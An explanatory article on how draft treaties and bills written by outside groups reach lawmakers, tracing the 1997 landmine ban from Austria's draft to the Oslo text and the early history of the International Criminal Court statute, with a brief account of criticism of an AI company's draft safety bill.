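# How model texts written by outside groups shape treaties and laws

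## What a model text is and how a draft becomes law

A model text is a full or partial draft of a treaty or bill, written by people who cannot adopt it themselves but hope that others will. Campaign groups, professors, lawyers' institutes, trade associations and companies write them, often before any government has asked for one. An "outside group" is any drafter with no vote on the final text, whatever its politics or budget. Only states can conclude a treaty and only a legislature can pass a statute, so an outside group has to get its draft to someone who can vote on it.

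### What counts as a model text

A model text has operative clauses that set out who must do what, from which date, who checks, and what happens to those who fail. In a position paper, by contrast, a group argues for an aim and leaves the wording to others. In a list of principles, it states what people ought to do, usually in terms general enough for nearly everyone to agree. A rough test of a model text is whether a legislator could introduce it, or a delegation could propose it in negotiations, without writing anything more. A single definition can pass that test if it would fit into a larger document as it stands.

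Much of the difference between a list of principles and a model text is that drafters of a model text have to choose words that set how strongly each provision binds a country. The *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2021), a manual for diplomats new to environmental treaties, has a glossary of these words. "Shall" almost always binds. "Shall endeavour" binds a country only to try. "Should" is advice, "may" creates no obligation, and a phrase like "as appropriate" leaves the decision to the country that is supposed to act.

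In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic drew criticism for the wording of a draft federal bill it had been circulating to members of Congress. Many people would accept the principle that a government should be able to stop the release of a dangerous AI model, and that principle alone would probably have drawn no comment. But according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the draft let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Most of the restriction comes from the words "only" and "imminent". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. By 20 October, the company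 had promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A government's own draft may read exactly like an outside group's, but the government can put its draft forward and then vote for it. Some bodies are harder to classify. At the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, employers' and workers' delegates vote on treaties alongside governments, so an employers' federation with a seat there is not an outside group. The UN's International Law Commission, a permanent panel of legal experts, has no vote on the treaties it drafts, but states elect its members and expect its drafts, so those drafts start with a status that no private body's text has.

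### Who writes them and what they have to offer

A campaign coalition brings public pressure, contacts in many countries and close knowledge of the harm it wants to end. The Climate Action Network, for instance, has represented about 300 environmental groups in climate talks. Coalition members also have more freedom than diplomats because they don't represent a country.

An expert panel brings technical competence and some distance from the parties' interests, but it is usually slow. The United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985), a survey of how treaties come about, counted nine steps in the International Law Commission's procedure and found no limit on how long they could take. Professional code bodies, such as the American Law Institute, work similarly but mostly on domestic law. The Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, offers legislatures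 a worked-out code with a commentary explaining each choice, which few legislative offices have the staff to produce.

Trade associations know how a rule would affect their industry, and they can keep representatives at negotiations for years. Farming, seed, drug, shipping and food companies formed a coalition during the talks on the Biosafety Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms. Its main service was providing information about biotechnology. In US state politics, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which has industry support, brings lawmakers and corporate lobbyists together at annual conferences and gives the lawmakers model bills. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who has studied ALEC, thinks these relationships matter as much as the model bills, because new legislators may know that they are pro-business without knowing which bills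 that implies.

Among outside groups that draft bills, a single company has the most exact knowledge and the plainest motive. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of copied state bills with USA Today and The Arizona Republic. One of the bills was meant to shield the packaging firm Crown Cork & Seal from asbestos claims that followed a 1960s merger. Joe Haveman, the state senator who sponsored it in Michigan, drafted the state's version with a lobbyist from a law firm in the state capital. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," Haveman said.

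All of them also offer free labour. At one round of climate talks, the European Union and another bloc of rich countries each had six times as many delegates per country as the main group of developing countries. A delegation of one or two people can't follow every issue, let alone draft text on it. Outsiders with finished wording presumably matter most to delegations this small and to legislators with few staff.

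### The treaty route

There is no single procedure for making a treaty. The United Nations reviewers would make only one generalisation, that a small body nearly always handles the early stages and a body representing all the likely parties handles the last.

First, a government, expert group, secretariat or non-governmental organisation proposes a treaty. The reviewers did not find that a proposal's origin particularly affected what happened to it afterwards. That may well be true of the basic suggestion that a treaty should exist, but it is less obviously true of proposed wording.

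Institutions differ a good deal in when they produce a first draft. Outsiders and governments sometimes have one ready before the formal process begins. The International Labour Organization asks governments to react to precise provisions as early as its first questionnaire. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which writes treaties on matters such as cross-border family and commercial disputes, generally waits until the experts' second meeting to start drafting, so as not to narrow the options too soon. Institutions that draft early are presumably more receptive to a group that arrives with a finished text.

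Negotiators next settle on a base text, the document they agree to work from and amend. The chair of the talks has a large say in this. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook* (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chair can propose that countries have aired enough views to start drafting, then either assemble a text with the secretariat's help or take up one that a state has put forward. The main obstacle for outside groups is that observers, who include campaign groups, companies and academics, usually cannot make formal proposals, and chairs usually keep non-governmental observers out of the small drafting groups. Observers can still suggest text in the corridors, advise a delegation, or join one. Their best chance comes early, because delegations normally pass a draft around informally to gather support before formally proposing it. A few forums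 are more open. In the biodiversity convention's working group on indigenous peoples and local communities, an observer may present a proposal if one state supports it.

Once there is a base text, negotiators put square brackets around whatever they have not yet agreed. For example, a draft might say that countries in a dispute "must" go to the International Court of Justice. A delegation that objects can ask for brackets around "must" and propose "may", which would make the court optional. Both words then stay in the draft until one side gives way. Silence counts as consent, so a delegation that misses the session has in effect accepted the clause. The *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* advises defending the substance and giving up particular words, since a skilled opponent can leave a phrase untouched and change everything around it. For the same reason, a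 campaign's phrase surviving in the final text does not prove that the campaign succeeded.

As brackets pile up, the chair may issue a revised version called a chair's text, which InforMEA's *Chair's text* defines as a presiding officer's proposal to help the meeting reach consensus. Revision can shorten a text drastically. *Texts*, a chapter of the book *The Organization of Global Negotiations*, describes how more than 430 pages of written proposals for the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases were cut to 25. The chair's rewriting gives outsiders another chance to influence the text, because chairs often take account of what non-governmental groups have told them. After that, outsiders have fewer chances. Lawyers check the wording, and their instructions may forbid them to change the substance, as happened with the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2015.

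A diplomatic conference, a meeting of delegates with authority to settle the final text, then adopts the treaty. The default rule is a two-thirds majority, though many bodies prefer to keep negotiating until nobody objects. Delegates do reopen parts of the draft at this stage, but often not many. The conferences that adopted the UN's early environmental agreements, for example, made relatively few changes. A state then signs the treaty to show that it means to join, and becomes bound when it ratifies, often after a vote in its own parliament. Outside groups can still campaign for or against ratification, but the text is fixed by then. A state can, however, use a reservation to exempt itself from a particular clause if the treaty allows it. Ratification can take years, and some treaties never get enough ratifications to take effect.

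### The route of a state bill

A bill in a US state needs only one willing legislator to get started. California shows the stages clearly, but it uses the word "sponsor" differently. In treaty talks and most legislatures, a sponsor is the government or legislator who formally puts a text forward. In California, that legislator is called the author, and the sponsor is the outside party that brought the idea or the language, as the California Globe explains. KCET's *Do California Lawmakers Actually Write Our Laws?* reported that more than a quarter of the roughly 4,800 bills in one session had such a sponsor, and that legislators and their staff do not always list them.

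In California, the outside group pitches its idea to one of the 120 legislators. If one agrees to be the author, the text goes to the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own lawyers. Even wording from an outside group has to go through this office, according to Capitol Weekly. The California State Assembly says that whoever originated a bill may check that it contains the provisions they want in the correct form.

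An official drafting office may leave an outside group's text almost unchanged. The California Globe treats the sponsor's authorship as fairly unimportant, since the state's drafting office drafts every bill and all the other legislators can amend it. But in Wisconsin in 2017, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's lawyers a bill on campus speech from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative policy group in Arizona, and asked that it be "drafted as stated". The resulting bill matched the institute's nearly word for word. In Pennsylvania, the director of the equivalent office told reporters that it frequently copies from model legislation and that the choice belongs to the legislator.

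After introduction, the bill goes to a policy committee, normally no sooner than 30 days later, and to a fiscal committee if it costs the state money. Outsiders can testify, and a legislator who did not write the bill may rely heavily on their testimony. When Jerry Sonnenberg, a Colorado senator, presented an asbestos bill modelled on ALEC's, one of the experts called to explain it was a lawyer who was also a paid consultant to an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce. Sonnenberg said afterwards that he had not known about this connection.

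Legislators can amend a bill at any point, in committee or on the floor, so a group that missed the introduction can still get its language in. It can also use a "spot bill", which IVN defines as a bill that makes a trivial change to existing law and holds a place for the real content. A spot bill doesn't go to a policy committee until someone amends it substantively. Most bills need 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 21 in the 40-member Senate. If the second house changes the bill and the first rejects the changes, three members from each house meet in a conference committee to agree on one version. These meetings come at short notice near the end of a session, and a sponsor with nobody in Sacramento that week may lose a clause without hearing about it. The governor then normally has 12 days to sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it, and two-thirds of each house can override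 a veto.

### Four possible results

When a model text reaches a particular government, legislature or negotiation, one of four things can happen:

1. It becomes the base text, and everyone else has to argue by amending it.
2. Drafters take over single clauses or definitions and put them into a text of their own.
3. It changes what people demand, though none of its words survive.
4. Nobody with a vote makes any use of it.

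A model text can have different results in different places, and its result in one place can change over time. The Goldwater Institute's campus speech bill became law in Arizona and North Carolina. In Wisconsin it was the base text of a bill that failed, but its ideas went into new university rules, which moved it from the first result to something like the third. ALEC's asbestos model became law in 12 of the at least 32 states where legislators introduced it, while Colorado's legislature rejected it in 2017 and 2018. A model can also become the base text of a bill without becoming law. The 2019 investigation found at least 10,000 state bills copied almost entirely from models over eight years, and governors signed a little over a fifth of them.

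Some of these results are easier to detect than others. Software that compares documents will find a copied bill and may find a copied clause, but the reporters acknowledged that theirs could not detect a bill that put a borrowed idea in new words. Campaigns can most easily claim this third result because it is the hardest to prove.

Testimony doesn't settle where a bill's text came from either, because legislators have reasons to hide an outside author and the outside groups have reasons to advertise their part. The reporters interviewed more than 50 legislators who had sponsored copied bills. Half knew where the text came from, 20 did not know or claimed to have written at least part of it, and five insisted that the work was their own despite passages that matched the model nearly verbatim.

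The base text of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines came from the Austrian government, although campaigners are often said to have written the treaty. The campaign had a competing draft of its own. The statute of the International Criminal Court, also often attributed to civil society, grew from a draft by the International Law Commission. Private groups of jurists wrote alternatives, some of which fed into the negotiations.

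## How a campaign's draft reached governments: the landmine ban

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, often called the Ottawa treaty, bars its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It now has 162 members. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, had called for such a ban since 1992, and in 1997 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. The base text was Austria's rather than the campaign's own draft, so any influence the campaign had on the wording should show up in the changes that Austria and others made to it.

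### The draft that Austria already had

Until 1997, the main international rules on mines were in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The convention's members revised the protocol in 1995 and 1996 by consensus, so any one of them could block a change. The version they adopted on 3 May 1996 restricted mines without banning them. In April 1996, Werner Ehrlich, who represented Austria in the talks, grew frustrated and informally drafted a treaty to ban mines. His draft gave countries that joined one year to destroy their stocks and five years to clear the mines they had already laid.

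Hardly anyone wanted the draft treaty. Ehrlich presented it to sympathetic governments and campaigners on 28 April, but they thought a treaty so unlikely that they did not discuss it. The Quaker UN Office in Geneva hosted a first, sceptical debate in June, and in July it sent the text to three governments and a few campaign groups. An outside group was now circulating an official's draft, the reverse of the usual pattern. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to Ottawa to plan the next steps towards a ban. The European Union blocked distribution of Ehrlich's improved version there, and even the campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, feared that a treaty project would take time away from urgent practical measures.

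Ehrlich told the conference anyway that a complete draft existed and that Austria would host negotiations on it. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, took up the idea and closed the meeting by inviting every government back to Ottawa to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. That fourteen-month deadline would probably have looked unrealistic without an existing text. The invitation surprised the governments there. Only about 50 worldwide had publicly backed a full ban, according to Maslen and Herby's *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998), a clause-by-clause history by two members of the ICRC's delegation to the final negotiations. The conference's agenda for action gave Austria the job of producing the first draft, which made it the sponsor. By November, Austria had sent the draft out through its embassies.

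### The campaign's draft and the meetings of 1997

The campaign's own draft is dated January 1997. *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998) records that the campaign circulated it to governments as a free-standing document. By then governments had had the Austrian draft for about two months, and Austria's ambassador in Geneva, Kreid (1997), was telling delegations that the first expert meeting would start from it. Belgium had also written a draft, which appears to have had little effect.

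The expert meeting took place in Vienna from 12 to 14 February 1997, with 111 states attending. The campaign could attend the plenary sessions, where it asked for a comprehensive ban, rapid destruction of stockpiles, a duty to destroy mines already in the ground, and detailed reporting on stocks and minefields. Maresca (2009), in *Expert Meeting on the Convention for the Prohibition of Antipersonnel Mines*, explains that Austria called the meeting so that states could discuss the treaty's content in general terms, not negotiate specific language. That left Austria with a great deal of discretion. States did not put brackets around disputed words, so after each meeting Austrian officials decided what the comments amounted to and rewrote the text.

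Austria issued a second draft on 14 March. In April Germany hosted a meeting in Bonn on verification, the measures members would use to check on one another, and in mid-May Austria issued a third draft. At a larger conference in Brussels in June, 97 states signed a declaration supporting a ban. According to a United Nations (2010) history of the treaty, the declaration also confirmed Austria's third draft as the basis for the final negotiations. Those negotiations opened in Oslo on 1 September, and the conference there adopted the treaty on 18 September.

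The table compares the first Austrian draft with the final treaty on eight points. The campaign's column gives the positions it took during the talks, because accounts of the negotiations describe these more fully than the clauses of its January draft.

| Clause | What the campaign wanted | First Austrian draft, late 1996 | Final treaty, September 1997 | Who pressed for the change, and whether it held |
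|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an anti-personnel mine | Delete "primarily" | A mine "primarily designed" to explode near or on contact with a person | "Primarily" deleted | The campaign and the ICRC. Austria cut the word in its second draft, and the cut held |
| Anti-handling devices | No exemption for anti-vehicle mines that carry them | No express exemption | Express exemption | Austria added it in the second draft, using words from a statement by Germany and over 20 others. It held |
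| Destroying stockpiles | Rapid destruction | One year, with one more on request | Four years | Most states at Vienna wanted longer. Austria moved to three years, and Oslo to four |
| Clearing mined land | A duty to clear it | Five years, with two more on request | Ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten | Mined countries needed more time. The ICRC proposed the extensions, which held |
| Verification | Detailed reports on stocks and minefields | Reports, plus inspections on demand | More detailed reports, plus fact-finding missions that a majority of members can order | Mexico opposed verification and Germany wanted it. Their compromise held |
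| Non-state armed groups | Express coverage of every party to a conflict | Treaty applies "in all circumstances", including war | No express mention | The campaign and Colombia. They failed |
| Help for victims | Medical care plus social and economic reintegration | Nothing | States "in a position to do so" must help | The ICRC and the campaign. It held, but a stronger duty failed |
| Reservations | None | None | None | Several states tried to weaken or delete the clause at Oslo. They failed |

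### What moved and why

The campaign's clearest success was the removal of the word "primarily" from the definition of an anti-personnel mine. The 1996 protocol defined one as a mine "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, and the first Austrian draft kept that definition. A government could therefore keep a mine that kills people by claiming that it had some other main purpose. In *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, a report written between the Brussels and Oslo meetings, Wurst cites Stephen Goose, who chaired the steering committee of the US campaign and pointed out that Britain had reclassified one of its anti-personnel mines as "a runway denial mine" before it came to support the ban. A speaker at the 1996 protocol talks had already warned, according to the UN record, that the definition would introduce "a dangerous ambiguity".

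At Vienna, opinion was about evenly divided over whether to change the definition. The campaign and the ICRC pressed for the word "primarily" to be removed, more governments came to agree, and Austria took it out in March. Austria may not have needed much persuading. Its own mine law, which its UN ambassador sent to the United Nations (Sucharipa, 1997), took effect on 1 January 1997 and defined an anti-personnel mine without the word. Austria presumably kept "primarily" in its first treaty draft because so many governments had just accepted it in the protocol. If so, the campaign's pressure allowed Austria to use the definition it already preferred.

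The campaign also lost ground in Austria's second draft, which exempted from the ban anti-vehicle mines fitted with anti-handling devices. These devices set off a mine when someone tampers with it, and many armies use them so that enemy soldiers cannot simply lift the mines. Wurst thought many governments would have dropped out if the treaty had touched anti-tank mines, while Goose called the exempted mines the "functional equivalent" of those the treaty would ban. At Oslo, Britain got the definition of an anti-handling device widened to cover attempts to "otherwise intentionally disturb" a mine. A number of states answered that a mine so sensitive that an innocent touch would detonate it should count as an anti-personnel mine. The treaty does not state this, and the ICRC announced that it would watch how governments applied the clause.

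The campaign ended up with weaker deadlines than Austria had originally offered. Walkling (1997) reported in *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* that almost every state at Vienna thought one year was too short for destroying stockpiles. Clearance was a harder problem, because a heavily mined country could need decades and would be in breach of the treaty almost from the day it joined. Austria's second draft tried to solve this by setting a ten-year deadline for minefields and none for mines scattered elsewhere. Britain wanted an exception for land of little economic value, with the Falkland Islands in mind. The ICRC proposed keeping the ten years and letting countries apply for more time, so that other members could judge their progress and the help they needed. Delegates at Oslo adopted this proposal and applied the ten-year deadline to all mined land.

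The campaign also failed to get a numerical limit on the mines that members may keep for training people to find and clear them. It objected strenuously at Oslo to the lack of a figure, and Italy had asked for one too. Delegates settled on "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and several announced that they took this to mean a couple of thousand at most. Afterwards Norway decided to keep 50, Canada 1,500, and Spain and Italy 10,000 each. The delegates' stated understanding evidently restrained governments less than a number in the text would have.

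The first draft's provisions on verification were far more intrusive than those in the final treaty. Any member could have demanded an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and a board of experts would have had to order it within 24 hours unless the request was frivolous, abusive or beyond the treaty's scope. Walkling reported that no delegate at Vienna supported any verification regime. Maslen and Herby describe a split there, with some states pushing hard for strict checks. Their version seems likelier, since Germany organised the Bonn meeting on verification alone and 121 countries came. States sceptical of strict checks argued that a clear rule mattered most in a humanitarian treaty. Saint Lucia, speaking for the Organization of American States, said that Central American countries preferred sharing information and getting help with clearance to a system for catching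 violators.

After Bonn, the terms "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection" disappeared from the draft. Under the final treaty, a member that doubts another's compliance can ask for an explanation, which is due within 28 days. If the answer does not satisfy that member, a meeting of members can vote by simple majority to send a fact-finding mission of up to 14 days. In *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, an account of the Oslo conference, Velin (1997) noted that negotiators also softened the vocabulary, calling the country under suspicion a "requested" state rather than an "inspected" one, as an arms control treaty would. The campaign then took on much of the checking itself. In 1998 it launched the Landmine Monitor, which reports yearly on what each government does.

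The campaign failed to get a rule binding rebels as well as governments. Colombia, which was fighting an insurgency, wanted the same rule. Austria's first draft had a general clause on scope that could have included it. Delegates at Vienna thought the clause unnecessary because the treaty's members would already promise never to use mines under any circumstances, and Austria dropped it. The final treaty covers rebels only indirectly, by requiring each member to punish anyone on its territory who breaks the ban. When Colombia signed, it declared that it read the treaty as covering all warring parties, and no government objected.

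Of the eight points in the table, help for survivors is where outside groups most clearly added something that Austria had not written. *Adoption of the Convention*, the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official history, acknowledges that none of the three Austrian drafts had anything on it. The ICRC asked for a clause in its comments on the third draft, the campaign proposed at Oslo that it also cover survivors' social and economic reintegration, and the treaty included both. Delegates refused to put victim assistance among the basic obligations in Article 1, and the words "in a position to do so" let each government judge what it can afford. Even so, the official history counts the treaty as the first multilateral arms control agreement to deal with the needs of a weapon's victims.

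### Words that came from earlier treaties

Some of the treaty's wording is older than either draft, so phrases shared by the campaign's text and the final treaty are weak evidence that Austria copied the campaign. The campaign's draft has the same title as the 1992 Chemical Weapons Convention, except that it adds "transfer" and replaces chemical weapons with mines. The mine treaty repeats the chemical treaty word for word where it forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to break it, and where it rules out reservations.

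The order of events can also mislead about borrowing. Austria's first draft prohibited the use of mines because they "are deemed to be excessively injurious", and some governments complained that this made them sound like past lawbreakers. In March Austria replaced the sentence with a promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines. The campaign's draft was dated two months earlier, so the timing fits borrowing, but the phrase also opens the list of obligations in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had clearly inspired Austria's first draft.

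The definitions came mostly from the 1996 protocol. The treaty's definition of "transfer" repeats the protocol's almost exactly, and the protocol's was based on the one that the UN's register of arms sales had used since 1993. Austria also copied the protocol's definition of an anti-handling device unchanged, and Britain later added to it. Because the treaty reused the protocol's wording on transfer, it also left unclear whether a "transfer" requires both moving the mines across a border and handing over ownership, or only one of these. This later mattered to members of NATO, the Western military alliance, which had to decide whether American mines could pass through their territory.

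Borrowed wording can also be dropped in later drafts. The first Austrian draft adopted a US proposal from the protocol talks that would have required members to prosecute anyone who wilfully killed or seriously injured people with mines in a war, whatever the person's nationality. In March, Austria reduced this to a general duty to prevent and punish violations. At Oslo, Switzerland tried to restore part of the requirement, for members' own nationals, but failed.

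The case that the campaign influenced the treaty rests on changes that came after it asked for them and had no obvious earlier model. The best candidates are the deletion of "primarily", for which the campaign shares credit with the ICRC, and the line on survivors' reintegration. Wurst wrote that the third Austrian draft contained a number of elements from the campaign's draft, but did not say which ones.

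### The rules at Oslo

By the time the Oslo conference opened, the Austrian text was close to what the campaign wanted, except that it exempted anti-vehicle mines and lacked clauses on armed groups and victims. The campaign aimed mainly to keep other governments from weakening the text, and the conference rules did much to prevent this.

Only the 90 states that had formally supported the Brussels Declaration could vote, and another 32 attended as observers. The declaration committed its signatories to a comprehensive ban and to the Austrian base text, so a government had to accept both before it could vote. Russia came as an observer, and China stayed outside the process.

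Norway, the host, had also set a rule that a two-thirds majority could decide any question on which delegates failed to agree. Countries that wanted to change the Austrian text therefore needed the support of two-thirds of the participants. African states made up about a third of the participants and were united in opposing exceptions. They included heavily mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique. Jacob Selebi, the South African ambassador who chaired the conference, never had to call a vote. According to Velin, Selebi and the delegates helping to run the talks could simply state the majority view, because everyone could work out how a vote would go.

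The United States and several other governments would have preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing body of 61 states that decides by consensus. In June 1997 it appointed a coordinator to consult on whether it might discuss mines, and even that decision could pass only after the Syrian delegate left the room. A friendly sponsor would have been of limited use there, because a single opponent could have blocked its draft.

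At Oslo the campaign had only the limited rights of an observer. On one occasion the ICRC consulted it and suggested language that no government would formally propose. Some campaigners avoided these limits by joining national delegations. The delegations of Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included at least one person from a non-governmental organisation. Velin reports that some of them negotiated the article on international assistance, which covered mine victims, for their governments.

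### The American and Australian amendments

Delegates tabled at least 57 amendments in Oslo. The most contentious came from the United States, which had been an observer for months and announced only on 18 August that it would take part. To keep its mines in South Korea, it proposed an exception for operations under a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice. It also wanted an exemption for mixed munitions, which protect anti-tank mines by scattering anti-personnel mines among them. Finally, it wanted to let members put off their obligations for years and to make it easier for a country under threat to withdraw from the treaty.

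The conference accepted none of the American demands. On the mixed munitions, American negotiators also tried to redefine "anti-handling device" to include any anti-personnel mine "near" an anti-tank mine. One delegate compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". Delegates discussed the Korean exception at length, inside and outside the hall, before rejecting it. They also considered letting any state defer its obligations for a set period, but the United States thought this did not go far enough, and the idea lapsed. Late in the conference, the Canadian prime minister telephoned President Bill Clinton to suggest dropping every American demand except a long deferral, which the campaign denounced. The Americans withdrew on 17 September rather than force a vote that Velin says they knew they would lose.

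Clinton complained that the treaty explicitly permitted other countries' anti-tank systems while banning the American one. The complaint had some merit. A group of governments had worked out the wording of the exemption for anti-handling devices a year earlier, and Austria had written it into the text in March, when the United States was still only observing.

Australia proposed exempting mines whose effects could be confined to combatants. Delegates rejected this, partly because they did not believe that anyone had such a mine or was developing one. Another Australian initiative led the conference to accept that the ban covers improvised explosives that work like anti-personnel mines. At least one government, probably Venezuela, asked to be allowed to use mines when its national security was in exceptional danger, but the others rejected this as fatal to the treaty.

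Major military powers stayed out of the treaty because its text was unambiguous. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never joined. Delegates at Oslo told each other that Russia and China would not have signed any real ban, so concessions to Washington would have achieved little, and this was probably true at the time. The treaty's strictness has also contributed to recent withdrawals. It allows no reservations, so a member that wants mines for one border has to leave altogether. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did so between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawal clause, which grew out of a Mexican proposal at Vienna, instead makes it harder for Ukraine to leave. A member at war when its notice period ends remains bound until the war is over, so Ukraine's announced departure should have no legal force while the fighting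 goes on.

### The campaign or the governments

*The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) gives the campaign most of the credit for the ban. It argues that non-governmental groups first got mines onto the international agenda, then changed how governments understood the weapon's legality by publicising victims' stories and shocking statistics. As late as 1994, every state accepted that mines were legal. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December 1997. Without the campaign, it is hard to explain how a weapon that nearly all armies used became unacceptable in a few years.

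The treaty's official history credits the campaign, the ICRC and a core group of states that included Austria, Canada, Norway and South Africa. Between them, these four governments wrote the text, set the deadline, and hosted and chaired the final conference. Maslen and Herby also see a division of labour among outsiders, in which the campaign could criticise governments by name while the ICRC, which had to stay neutral, had access to military officials. They also mention the luck of the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, who had publicised the harm mines do and died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

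These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Rutherford explains why governments came to want a ban, and expressly leaves the contents of the treaty aside. On the contents, the record supports crediting the governments. Ehrlich's draft existed eight months before the campaign's, and in October 1996 the campaign still thought a treaty project was premature. After that, its most effective work was pressing a sympathetic government over particular words. Writing a full treaty may have helped it choose those words, although the ICRC had opposed the word "primarily" since the protocol talks, before either draft reached governments.

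## Why the first text is hard to move: the International Criminal Court

At Oslo the landmine campaign mostly defended a text that Austria had written, and the two-thirds rule did much to protect it. A base text can be hard to change for two reasons. Under many procedures, its words stay until somebody gathers enough support to remove them. The second reason is anchoring, in which a first figure or proposal influences people's judgement and pulls the final result toward it, even without a rule. An outside group that wants its draft to be hard to change should know which of these it is relying on, because a change in the voting rule can suddenly remove the procedural protection.

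The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The International Law Commission finished a complete draft of the court's statute in 1994, and a committee of experts published an alternative a year later. In the summer of 1998, 160 states met in Rome to settle the final text.

### A clause with forty votes

Suppose 100 states are negotiating, all of them vote, and any amendment needs two-thirds, or 67 votes. Forty states like a certain clause and 60 dislike it. If the clause is already in the text, its opponents must move an amendment to delete it, and their 60 votes fall seven short. If the clause is missing, its supporters must move an amendment to insert it, and their 40 votes fall 27 short. Under this rule, any clause with between 34 and 66 supporters ends up in the treaty only if it was in the starting text.

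The example assumes that the text stands unless somebody amends it, and that states vote on the whole treaty only at the end. That final vote also needs 67 states, so the 60 opponents could defeat the treaty. The clause is safe only if at least 27 of them would rather have a treaty with the clause than no treaty. A clause its opponents mildly dislike is therefore much more likely to survive than one they would reject the whole treaty over.

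Other rules give other results:

| Rule | Clause already in the text | Clause missing from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds to amend | Stays: 60 votes to delete, 67 needed | Stays out: 40 votes to insert, 67 needed |
| Simple majority to amend | Goes: 60 votes to delete, 51 needed | Stays out |
| Every article must itself win two-thirds | Goes: 40 votes to keep, 67 needed | Stays out |
| Consensus | Unsettled: any opponent can block agreement on it | Unsettled: any supporter can hold out for it |

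The base text loses its advantage when each article must win its own vote. Under consensus the advantage shrinks, because an opponent can ask on the first day for brackets around a clause, which then has no better standing than a new proposal. The base text still has a practical advantage, because wording that nobody challenges goes through.

### What experiments on first offers measured

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The number plainly had nothing to do with the question, but the median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among people who had seen 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

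Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in *First Offers as Anchors*, tested whether the same thing happens in bargaining. In three experiments, pairs of people negotiated a price in a simulated deal. The side that made the first offer, whether buyer or seller, got the better price, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The advantage disappeared when the other side concentrated on the opener's alternatives to a deal, the opener's worst acceptable price, or its own target price.

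Orr and Guthrie (2006), in *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, pooled the results of such studies and found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the final one. Differences in opening figures were therefore associated with about a quarter of the variation in outcomes. The effect was weaker among experienced negotiators and where people had good information about what they were trading, and delegates who have spent three years on a statute have both experience and good information.

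Later work confirmed the basic effect and found limits to the bargaining advantage. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four estimation tasks with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The average effects ranged from about 1.3 to 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original experiment. Loschelder and colleagues (2014), in *The First-Mover Disadvantage*, found that an opening offer backfired when it revealed that both sides wanted the same thing on some issue, because the other side could then demand a concession in return for agreeing. A complete draft treaty could create the same problem because it reveals a great deal about what its drafters want.

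Nearly all these experiments test prices or other numbers rather than legal wording. One of the closer ones is Korobkin's *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules* (1998), in which law students advising an imaginary client valued a contract term more highly when the law already supplied it. Negotiators can also settle on a price halfway between two offers, but there is no obvious halfway point between a prosecutor who can open cases and one who can't. The size of the effect on prices is therefore weak evidence of how strongly a draft clause influences the final text.

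### From 60 articles to 128

Outside groups' model texts played a small part before any base text existed. The International Law Commission's *Draft Statute for an International Criminal Court with commentaries* (1994) records that the Commission's working group had a compilation of earlier draft statutes, some written by private bodies. The Commission kept its own draft short by leaving procedure largely to the future judges and the definitions of crimes to a separate code it was writing. In July 1994 it adopted 60 articles and recommended a conference to turn them into a treaty.

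France, Britain and the United States objected to calling a conference so soon. According to William Pace's *The Role of Non-Governmental Organizations*, supportive governments settled for a committee to study the subject first. Ghana's ambassador, who chaired the UN's legal committee, then left the chair to reintroduce the call for a conference on Ghana's behalf, but Norway blocked it with a motion to take no action. The setback helped persuade about 30 organisations to form the Coalition for an International Criminal Court in February 1995. Its convenor was Pace, who worked for the World Federalist Movement, a group that favours stronger international law.

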